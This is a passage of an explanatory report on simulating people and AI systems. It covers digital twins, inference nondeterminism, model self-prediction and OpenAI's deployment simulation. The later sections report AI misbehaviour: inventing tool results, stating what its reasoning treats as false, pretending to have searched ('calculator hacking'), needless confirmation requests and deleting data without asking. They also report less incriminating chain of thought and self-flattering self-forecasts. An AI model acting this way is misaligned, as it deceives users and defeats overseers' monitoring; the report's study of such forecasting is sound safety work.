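The twins' opinions were more favourable to both people and technology than the participants' were. Their answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare and more acceptance of algorithms that choose whom to hire. Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to get everything right. They did not show several well-documented human biases in new experiments, but they did show a strong one in a famous experiment, probably because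 the model was trained on text about it.

Park's team replied to these findings in their 2026 revision, with mixed success. Their twins built from demographic facts had the same faults as Peng's. But twins built from both an interview and a survey agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic model only 64 per cent, and they were slightly closer to the person than to her demographic stereotype. Their accuracy also varied less with education and income, but they were just as excessively rational in the economic games.

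### Measuring people against themselves

We can fairly expect a twin to predict a person's answers only as well as the person's own earlier answers do, for the same reason that the noise floor is the fair standard for an emulation. If the teacher changes a fifth of her answers between March and April, even a perfect record of her March answers will get a fifth of her April answers wrong.

Predictions can be more accurate than this ceiling. Suppose that each time she is asked some question, she has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes. Two of her own answers would then agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, and a perfect copy would agree with her equally often. A forecaster that always predicted yes would be right 80 per cent of the time, but it would be a worse copy because it would never say no.

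In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) used this ceiling to test whether models can follow a person who changes her mind. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). A model read part of a person's interview on one of these subjects and predicted her other current views on it. It also predicted how she would react to something new, for example how strongly she would support cameras if the operators kept the footage for only two days.

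The best system predicted 77.6 per cent of people's current views correctly, while people who answered again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 84.8 per cent of the time. For reactions to new situations, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted 68.6 per cent correctly, compared with 85.7 per cent for people's own consistency. The second task is scored leniently, since a prediction counts as correct if it falls within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. The human figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 people.

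The models mainly had trouble detecting when a person's view would change. In healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone would change her mind only 49 per cent of the time. When it detected a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time.

These studies use different questions and measures, but we can put them on a roughly common scale. We take the gap between how well a guess that ignores the individual matches a person's answers and how well she matches them herself when asked again, then calculate how much of that gap the twin closes.

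| Test | Guess that ignores the individual | Best or standard twin | Person's own consistency | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park: General Social Survey | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| HugAgent: current views | 65.8% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 62% |
| HugAgent: new situations | 58.2% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 38% |
| Peng: new studies | 73.4% | 74.8% | 81.7% | 17% |

The last row is the least precise because its consistency figure comes from different tasks, but the twins clearly do worse on questions further from what the person has already told the researchers.

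### Why a longer record helps so little

A person's answer to a question can be split into the average answer and the person's difference from that average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that digital twins, language models made to imitate particular people, mostly predict the average. In all four of its datasets, predicting that everyone would give the average human answer was more accurate than using the language model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher with a new question doesn't yet know its average answer. But it shows that accuracy in such studies can come mostly from predicting the average rather than individual differences.

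Ahn and colleagues used questions that the *Twin-2K-500* panel answered twice to estimate that 61 per cent of the variation in departures is stable rather than noise. Only 6 percentage points of that come from a general habit of answering high or low. The other 55 are specific to particular questions, as when the teacher dislikes most taxes but supports the bus tax because her sister can't drive. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

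The model doesn't use all the useful information in the record. An ordinary regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers to the question, explained 15 per cent of the variation in departures, compared with 5 per cent for the twins. But no method could predict much about a person's answer to a question on a subject the record doesn't cover.

How well a model imitates someone seems to depend on whether its record of that person covers the subject being predicted. Ahn's twins recovered far more of people's individual views on government policies than on other questions. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that when predicting personality, a subset of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the full record. In HugAgent, GPT-4o correctly identified 74.7 per cent of a person's current views when given her interview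 on the same subject. With her interview on a different subject, it scored 58.6 per cent, almost the same as with only her demographic background. This helps to explain why Park's twins did so much better than Peng's. A long interview about someone's life and opinions covers many of the same subjects as the General Social Survey, but has little to do with how she will rate the creativity of an idea.

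### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have brought at most small gains in predicting individuals. When Park's team replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, the accuracy of its interview twins rose from 85 to 87 per cent of people's own consistency, though the two versions may not have been scored on exactly the same questions. In Peng's studies, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1. In Ahn and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4 per cent of the variation in departures, more than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, which explained between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent.

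Twins do slightly better at reproducing typical human errors. Zhang and Ma checked whether twins reproduced 16 psychological effects that the real panel had shown. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, compared with 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models and 5 or 6 for the other three models tested. Models' knowledge often prevents them from making these errors. When people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a misleading figure, their guesses shift towards it, but twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. Developers train models to give correct answers, so there is no particular reason to expect a more capable model to be better at reproducing a particular person's errors.

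Further training on human answers can make a model worse at imitating particular people. After Peng's team trained GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before, so the added variation did not match the individuals being imitated. Training on the same questions that the model has to predict works better. Park's team trained an open model on other participants' interviews and answers to the same survey, and it reached 75.2 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

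### Correcting the twins

A more promising method corrects the twins' answers afterwards. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, noticed that twins can be wrong about individuals but still show how answers to different questions are related. Suppose real voters have answered questions about parking fees and cycle lanes, but nobody has asked them about the bus tax. The researchers would ask the twins all three questions and fit a rule that predicts a twin's view of the tax from its views on parking and cycling. They would then apply the rule to the real voters' answers to predict their views of the tax.

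The correction was tested on film ratings from 500 people. The task was to predict how each person would rate a film without using any real ratings of that film. The uncorrected twins' predictions had a correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding the person's other ratings to the prompt raised it to 0.406, and the correction raised it to 0.516. Across all the tests, the best version improved the correlation by between 11 and 417 per cent, although large percentage gains are easiest to reach when the starting correlation is close to zero. The corrected prediction is also less of a simulation, because it is a number from a formula and can't answer follow-up questions.

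One valid way to replace some human respondents with digital twins is to collect twins' answers for a large group and real answers for part of it, then use the real answers to correct the twins' average error. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, stress that this correction can remove a bias but cannot supply missing information about individuals. In the simplest case, estimating an average with an unlimited supply of twins, the share of human respondents replaced is at most the square of the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. A survey that needed 1,000 people would still need at least 960 with a correlation of 0.2, and at least 750 with a correlation of 0.5.

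Wang and colleagues applied this approach to 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people would depart from them. Newer models and richer records improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants needed. The gains were often unstable when researchers had only a few real answers to correct the twins' answers with.

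### Bodies, cultures and a pocket watch

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that better data would solve the problem. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue that we can learn about real humans from a simulated one only if they are alike in their bodies, environments, personal and evolutionary histories, cultures, institutions and the mechanisms that select their actions. A judge's ruling, for example, depends on laws, precedents, lawyers and a jury as well as on the judge's brain, so a program without these has at best learned what rulings look like.

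They compare such a program to an animated picture of a pocket watch. Someone who has observed a real watch for a few hours could write a few lines of code that move the hands at the right speeds. But the picture would keep going after several days without winding, and water or a strong magnet wouldn't affect it. It would match the watch only in the conditions its programmer had observed.

The argument fits some of the evidence fairly well, since the twins do worst on new situations and unpublished experiments. But it goes too far if it means that such models cannot stand in for people at all. A model can predict what people do without having a body or culture. The regression that outperformed Ahn's twins has neither, and nor do the formulas election forecasters have used for decades. Language models also learn from text by people who had bodies, childhoods and judges, and some of the effects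 of those things are visible in what they wrote. Researchers can measure how much is visible by comparing, question by question, how well a model matches people's answers with how consistently people repeat their own. Kugele and colleagues themselves accept that a sufficiently similar virtual human may be possible in theory.

### When the group is enough

Forecasting a vote requires only the group's average, but digital twins do not predict even that reliably. In Peng's studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, about the error one would expect from asking ten people chosen at random. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, that would be an error of about 18 percentage points.

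Group-level results are more useful for choosing what to study. A researcher with five possible experiments may only need to know which is likely to show the largest effect. In the five experiments that Park's team tried, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. Simulations from a short self-description did about equally well, so the long interviews were unnecessary for this purpose. But the simulated effects were too large, by a median factor of 4.9 even with the richest records. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned one from an effect inflated that much would recruit about 1/24 of the people needed.

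Sorting people in bulk falls in between. If a charity wrote only to the tenth of the public whose twins looked most generous, and the correlation were 0.2, the recipients would be about a third of a standard deviation more generous than average. Over 100,000 letters, that could be worth a lot of money. But a correlation of 0.2 would be a poor basis for letting a twin negotiate on someone's behalf or for predicting what a particular opponent will do, though the accuracy needed depends on the stakes.

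Simulated people used to test an AI only need to be realistic as a group, so the distortions matter more than the low correlation. The AI might find it suspicious if everyone in a town knew the number of African countries, trusted strangers and held similar opinions, even if each resident seemed convincing alone.

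## Can one AI system simulate another exactly?

A language model is much easier to simulate than a person because its state is stored in a file and its rules are a program. Copying the file doesn't harm the original, and engineers wrote the program, so nobody has to discover the rules by experiment. Anyone with the file and the program can run a second copy for about what it costs to run the original.

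Take a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion (10¹¹) weights to produce each token and writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a second. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model needs

2 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 100 tokens per second = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

That is about 2 per cent of what one H100 can do with its tensor cores, which suit language models but not brain simulations. It is also 1/700,000 of the brain model's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

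Memory matters more than arithmetic here, as it does for brains. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s. But the program has to read every weight for each token, which means reading 20 terabytes a second, and that takes seven H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, the copy costs $14 an hour, compared with $40,000 for an emulated brain. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, but all the weights must be stored, so these models need more chips. Companies that serve language models process many users' requests together, using each reading of the weights for all of them, which makes each conversation far cheaper.

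### Why two runs of the same model differ

Two copies of a language model with identical weights can reply differently to the same prompt. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the program running it turns the scores into probabilities and then normally draws a token at random, which is called sampling. If "yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "no" has 30 per cent, the two copies will disagree 42 per cent of the time.

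This kind of randomness is easy to control. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so two copies with the same probabilities and seed will draw the same tokens. Users can also switch sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always choose the most probable token.

Even then, the replies can differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced 80 different replies with the temperature at zero. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The most common reply appeared only 78 times, so even the best single guess at the full text would have been wrong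 more than nine times in ten.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

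A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the chip splits each sum in whatever way is fastest for the number of requests it is handling. When the service is busy, the same request goes into a larger batch, so the chip adds the numbers in a different order and the model's scores for the next token shift slightly. If two tokens were almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

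The exact reply a user receives from a language model depends on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab found that running exactly the same batch of requests again gives exactly the same results, so the variation doesn't come from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as engineers had often assumed. To predict the exact words of a rival's AI on a commercial service, a simulator would therefore need to know about the service's other traffic as well as the model's weights.

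Most of these differences are harmless, such as naming Queens in one run and New York City, which includes Queens, in another. They can matter more in long tasks, where an early choice affects later ones. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which repeated runs of the same hosted model had gaps of up to 70 per cent between the best and worst scores on a task, at settings that should have removed all randomness.

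### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove the differences by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the method was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on this work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in their version at about 34 per cent.

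The slowdown can be much greater. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the time to produce one more token for each of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their own method takes 32.6 milliseconds. It fills every batch to the same size with dummy requests, so the chip keeps its sums in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of 11 needed exact repetition, the output of the whole batch fell by 56 per cent.

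Software that is supposed to repeat its results exactly doesn't always do so. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four setups from two leading serving programs. With a Llama model, three of the four matched every time, but with a Gemma model all four sometimes failed. Qin's team then wrote their own serving program and a computer-checked proof that it repeats its results exactly. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it was slower than ordinary software. Their test is stricter than most simulators need, because it counts any difference in the scores as a failure, even one too small to change a word. Neither team promises the same results on a different kind of chip.

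If engineers control both runs, they can thus reduce an AI's noise floor to zero, which nobody can do for a person. If they control only the copy, they can run it many times to estimate how often the model outputs "yes". The standard error of that estimate is at most five percentage points after 100 runs and at most half a point after 10,000.

### What the weights leave out

Under the definition that Qin and colleagues use, exact repetition requires the same prompt, as well as the same weights, hardware, software and random number generator state. The prompt for a chatbot's first reply may be a single question. But many AI systems are now agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and an agent's prompt can contain a month of its history.

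Suppose two companies use the same model to negotiate with suppliers. One tells its agent to pay up to $50,000, and the other allows up to $80,000. The agents have identical weights but will accept different offers. Their behaviour also depends on their notes from earlier sessions, the files they can open and the email they receive.

All this takes up very little space. A history of 100,000 tokens is about half a megabyte, or 1/400,000 of the weight file. But it is hard for an outsider to get, because the negotiator's instructions are secret even if it runs on an open model whose weights are public. Its owner can also change the limit in a few seconds after someone has made a copy.

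Tool results are harder to reproduce because they come from outside the agent. If the agent looks up a price or asks a colleague a question, the simulator has to supply the same answer. Recordings of the original's work can provide that answer, but only until the copy does something the original didn't. Some agents also pass work to other agents, and the simulator would need those agents' states too.

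### Asking a model to predict itself

A simulator without the target's weights can often query the target itself. Many developers sell access to their models, so anyone who can write out a situation can see how the model responds. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that investigates models this way for $1 to $2 a case. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software gave two of the code's variables more neutral names, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

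This doesn't work if the situation includes text that the simulator can't see, or is too long or dangerous to stage. In those cases, it would help if a model could say what it would do without doing it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested whether models can do this, and whether they have "privileged access", meaning information about themselves that outsiders can't get from the models' behaviour.

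The researchers asked models questions such as what the second letter of their reply to a certain prompt would be. Before being trained for this task, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour, and tested all of them on new tasks.

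Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6 per cent of the time. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

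Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter, a model might compute the word it would have written and then pick out the letter. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model produces a story over hundreds of steps, and it can't do all of them internally before giving a one-word answer.

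### The dispute over self-knowledge

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) offered a simpler explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*: a model predicts itself well because no other model is as similar to it. They compared the probabilities that 21 open models gave to sentences with the models' answers when asked which sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of very different ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Among models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, a model's answers matched the others' probabilities about as well as its own.

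The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Song's team used models without any special training, and even Binder's models could hardly predict themselves before training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that Binder's result doesn't show that a model can observe its own internal states, because a model that simulates its own next step would do just as well. This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection, but self-simulation is good enough for anyone who only wants to forecast the model's behavior.

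Later experiments provide some support for a self-advantage. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether removing a hint or other cue from the prompt would change its answers. The training examples described an earlier version of the model, which behaved slightly differently. Where the two versions differed, the model's predictions matched its current behaviour in 63 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the task. On one task, the researchers also altered the model's internal activity. Alterations that changed its answer tended to change its prediction in the same direction (correlation 0.89), as expected if the model used the same computation for both.

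The advantage is small in more practical tests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each one would say about a similar patient. Seeing the explanation improved their predictions by 11 to 37 per cent of the maximum possible improvement. When the explanation came from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the figure was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the models' own explanations caused every predictor to get the model's answer wrong.

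*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity predicts if it will answer a question correctly. Another model's activity on the same question usually predicted this just as well, because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where two models differed, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

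Tests of the behaviour that safety researchers care about have found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each of them, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of lying, bias, cheating and similar conduct. They calculated how closely various forecasts followed each model's actual rates of this conduct.

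| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

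The best forecast of a model's behaviour was based on the behaviour of other models, with no input from the model itself. The models' estimates of their own behaviour were also too favourable. For harmful behaviours, the rates they estimated for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than those they estimated for AI agents in general.

These negative results are more consistent with Binder's than they first appear. Binder's models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts. Llama scored 74.5 per cent when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5 per cent when predicting Llama. A model seems to predict itself better than an outsider can mainly when the answer is short and depends on the model's quirks, such as which word it would choose next. A model can't work out in a single step whether it will cheat during a long task, and an outsider with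 good records can predict this as well or better.

But good records of other models' behaviour help predict a target model only where the models behave alike. On one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests of AI agents, the correlation with the target's behaviour was −0.09 for the other models' behaviour and only 0.11 for the target's own forecasts. Simulation would be most useful in such cases, and there seems to be no good substitute yet for running the model.

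### Imitating a model from its outputs

A simulator could distil the target into a model of its own instead of asking for forecasts. This works better if the target's developer shares the probabilities behind each token, because the imitation can learn to match them. Closed models usually provide only text, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, and text contains much less information. For example, if the target answers yes to a question 70 per cent of the time, a single look at the probabilities would show this. Estimating the figure from replies alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, requires asking the question about 2,100 times.

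Researchers who distil from text alone don't expect a perfect copy. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) aims only to make the imitation's replies indistinguishable from the target's on a limited set of tests. This standard is reasonable for everyday use, but it leaves out whatever the tests don't cover. If the target misbehaves once in 100,000 replies, a million replies will contain only about ten examples. If it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, a million replies may contain no examples.

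Song's results suggest that an earlier version of the target model, or an open model from the same family, would be a better basis for a simulation than a more capable but unrelated model. Simulating a model from the outside may also get easier as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that an observer can infer a model's beliefs from some of its answers, then use those beliefs to predict other answers. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so the observer needed less information about each setting.

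### An agent that does the opposite

Even unlimited computing power and perfect information about the target would not make every agent predictable. Let P be any program that reads a full description of an agent and forecasts whether it will buy or sell. Now build an agent D that gets P's forecast about D and does the opposite:

- If P forecasts that D will buy, D sells.
- If P forecasts that D will sell, D buys.

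Any forecast P makes about D is wrong. Replacing P with a better program doesn't help, because someone can build a new D that does the opposite of what the better program forecasts. This is a diagonal argument, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to prove that no program can determine for every other program whether that program will ever stop.

P could try to avoid this problem by forecasting the probability that D will buy. If D responds to a forecast of p by buying with probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. But D could instead sell whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or higher and buy whenever it is lower, which would make every forecast wrong.

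The argument works only if D learns the forecast, either because someone reveals it or because D can run P itself. If P's owner keeps the forecast secret and P is too large for D to run, nothing prevents P from being right. The retired teacher might vote against the bus tax to spite a canvasser who told her she would support it, but she can't defy a forecast she never hears. Most agents also have no reason to defy a forecast, though an AI competing with its predictor might.

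### Simulating oneself ahead of time

A similar argument limits how fast a machine can simulate itself. Suppose a program S could work out the output of any program in less time than that program takes to run on the same machine. Someone could then write a program Q that uses S to predict Q's own output and then prints something else. S would finish in time for Q to do this, so the prediction would be wrong. Therefore no simulator can be both always right and always faster than its target.

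A slower simulator avoids the contradiction. Q would wait for an answer that always takes longer than Q itself, so it would never print anything. A program can obtain a complete copy of its own code and simulate itself step by step, but it can't in general compute what it will do before it does it. The simulated program soon starts a simulation of its own, which starts another, and each one adds to the work. A real machine would also run out of memory. If it is using all of its 200 gigabytes, it has no room for another 200 gigabytes describing its own state.

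*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends limits of this kind from programs to physical devices, including those that predict, observe or remember. The limits arise because a device is part of the universe it draws conclusions about. Wolpert also defines a "strong inference device", the counterpart of a computer that can run any program, and proves that no universe can contain more than one.

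A simplified example shows why two machines can't both predict each other perfectly. Suppose machines A and B can each always predict the other's next answer. A gives the same answer it predicts B will give, while B gives the opposite of the answer it predicts A will give. If both predictions were right, the two answers would have to be both the same and different, so at least one machine must sometimes predict wrongly.

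These results rule out a predictor that never fails, but not one that is right 99 times in 100. They also allow shortcuts. If a program counts to a billion and then prints "done", we can predict what it will print without running it. Similarly, an AI that can't simulate itself in full can still check its records, find that it has approved nine out of ten refund requests, and predict that it will approve the next one.

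The limit on speed also applies only when the simulator and the target run on equally fast machines. If the original writes 100 tokens a second and its copy writes 200 on faster hardware, the copy will finish a ten-minute task in five minutes. The copy could get even further ahead of an agent that spends most of its day waiting for people to answer its emails, but the simulator would have to supply the answers.

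## How accurate can an AI's simulated surroundings be made?

A developer can make an exact copy of an AI model, but not of the customers, colleagues, websites and databases it will deal with after release. Safety tests therefore put the real model in simulated surroundings, and the results apply to real use only as far as those surroundings resemble the real ones. Suppose an agent that buys office supplies behaves well in 10,000 simulated purchases. If the simulated suppliers never undercharge it by mistake, the developer won't learn from the test whether the agent would point out such a mistake.

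### Replaying real conversations

The easiest way to get realistic surroundings is to reuse real ones. Williams and colleagues did this in the OpenAI study described earlier. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and delete everything after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
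4. Have another language model grade every reply against the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The last step is the most valuable, because it lets real use prove the forecast wrong.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations all came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of the models' real use.

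Of the 20 behaviours the researchers forecast for GPT-5.4, eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misconduct or related signs, such as inventing web search results. They fixed these forecasts after the model's release, because they had improved the simulator in the meantime, but before looking at the real rates. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

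### How good were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and it is easy to predict that they will stay that way. The team's published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, and 0.87 for assuming that every behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

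The simulation was more useful for predicting change. Only 13 cases could be compared in which the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent). OpenAI's existing tests, which use real conversations chosen because they made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7 (54 per cent). Across a wider set that included behaviours the existing tests don't cover, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

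The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
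| Using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Before seeing the results, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, but overall it did not. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but a few large misses, such as the last two rows, made its average score slightly worse. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

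Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best. A large predicted increase is a good reason to investigate, but developers can take little reassurance from a predicted fall. The simulation predicted that the last behaviour in the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would become less common. It became more common instead, and was 21 times as common as predicted. However, the team would have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, if they had been using the same method then.

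Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts also cover only the model, not the other safeguards used with it. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI expects users to see fewer forbidden replies than forecast because those safeguards block some of them.

### Where the errors came from

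A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulator differs from the real service. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the simulator. To isolate the effect of using older conversations, they compared this replay with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

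The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Using much older conversations raised the average error less than one might expect, from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's records.

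The team suspects the main cause was that it had generated the simulated replies with different software from the software that serves users. It has since fixed this, but when OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations for the GPT-5.6 safety report, the median error was still a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be explained by chance. The simulator had also changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its published GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. At that point, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were still the only ones it had made without knowing the outcome and then checked.

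### Tools that depend on the outside world

Tools are as much of a problem here as when copying an agent, because files, account balances or web pages may have changed since the recording. The simulation must also reflect the agent's own changes, so a file it deletes must be missing the next time it looks. Rebuilding all this exactly is often impractical. Running an unreleased model on live systems would avoid the problem, but it could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

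Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools an AI uses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, asking a judge model to pick the real ending of each session over the simulated one. The judge chose the simulated ending 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6 per cent when the simulator lacked the extra materials.

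The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so the result may overstate the simulator's realism. When OpenAI repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the simulated sessions won 42 per cent of the time, which is still close to an even split. The simulation also produced useful forecasts. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

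OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Companies without such detailed records can use a less faithful simulator. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), from the digital bank Nubank, describes a simulator for customer-service agents in which any tool that depends on changing records returns an invented reply in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes. According to the paper, the simulator caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but most of the engineering effort went into connecting it to the bank's systems and keeping the two in sync. Nubank uses the simulator to reject bad versions and decides what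 to deploy based on results from real customers.

### What a single reply cannot show

Deployment simulation usually stops after one reply, because the record doesn't contain the user's response to the new model. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how the new model would behave after its own earlier replies. Suppose a new model tends to make lonely users dependent on it over 50 replies. The simulation would test its fiftieth reply after 49 from a model without that tendency. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but the experiments were preliminary, and their graders judged only the final reply.

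A sample of old conversations can also miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. And old conversations lack the requests that people will make only after they discover what a more capable model can do.

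To detect deception, the graders rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This works only if that reasoning reveals what the model intends. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a fall in measured deception could be partly due to the model writing down less of this information.

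### Inventing the whole scene

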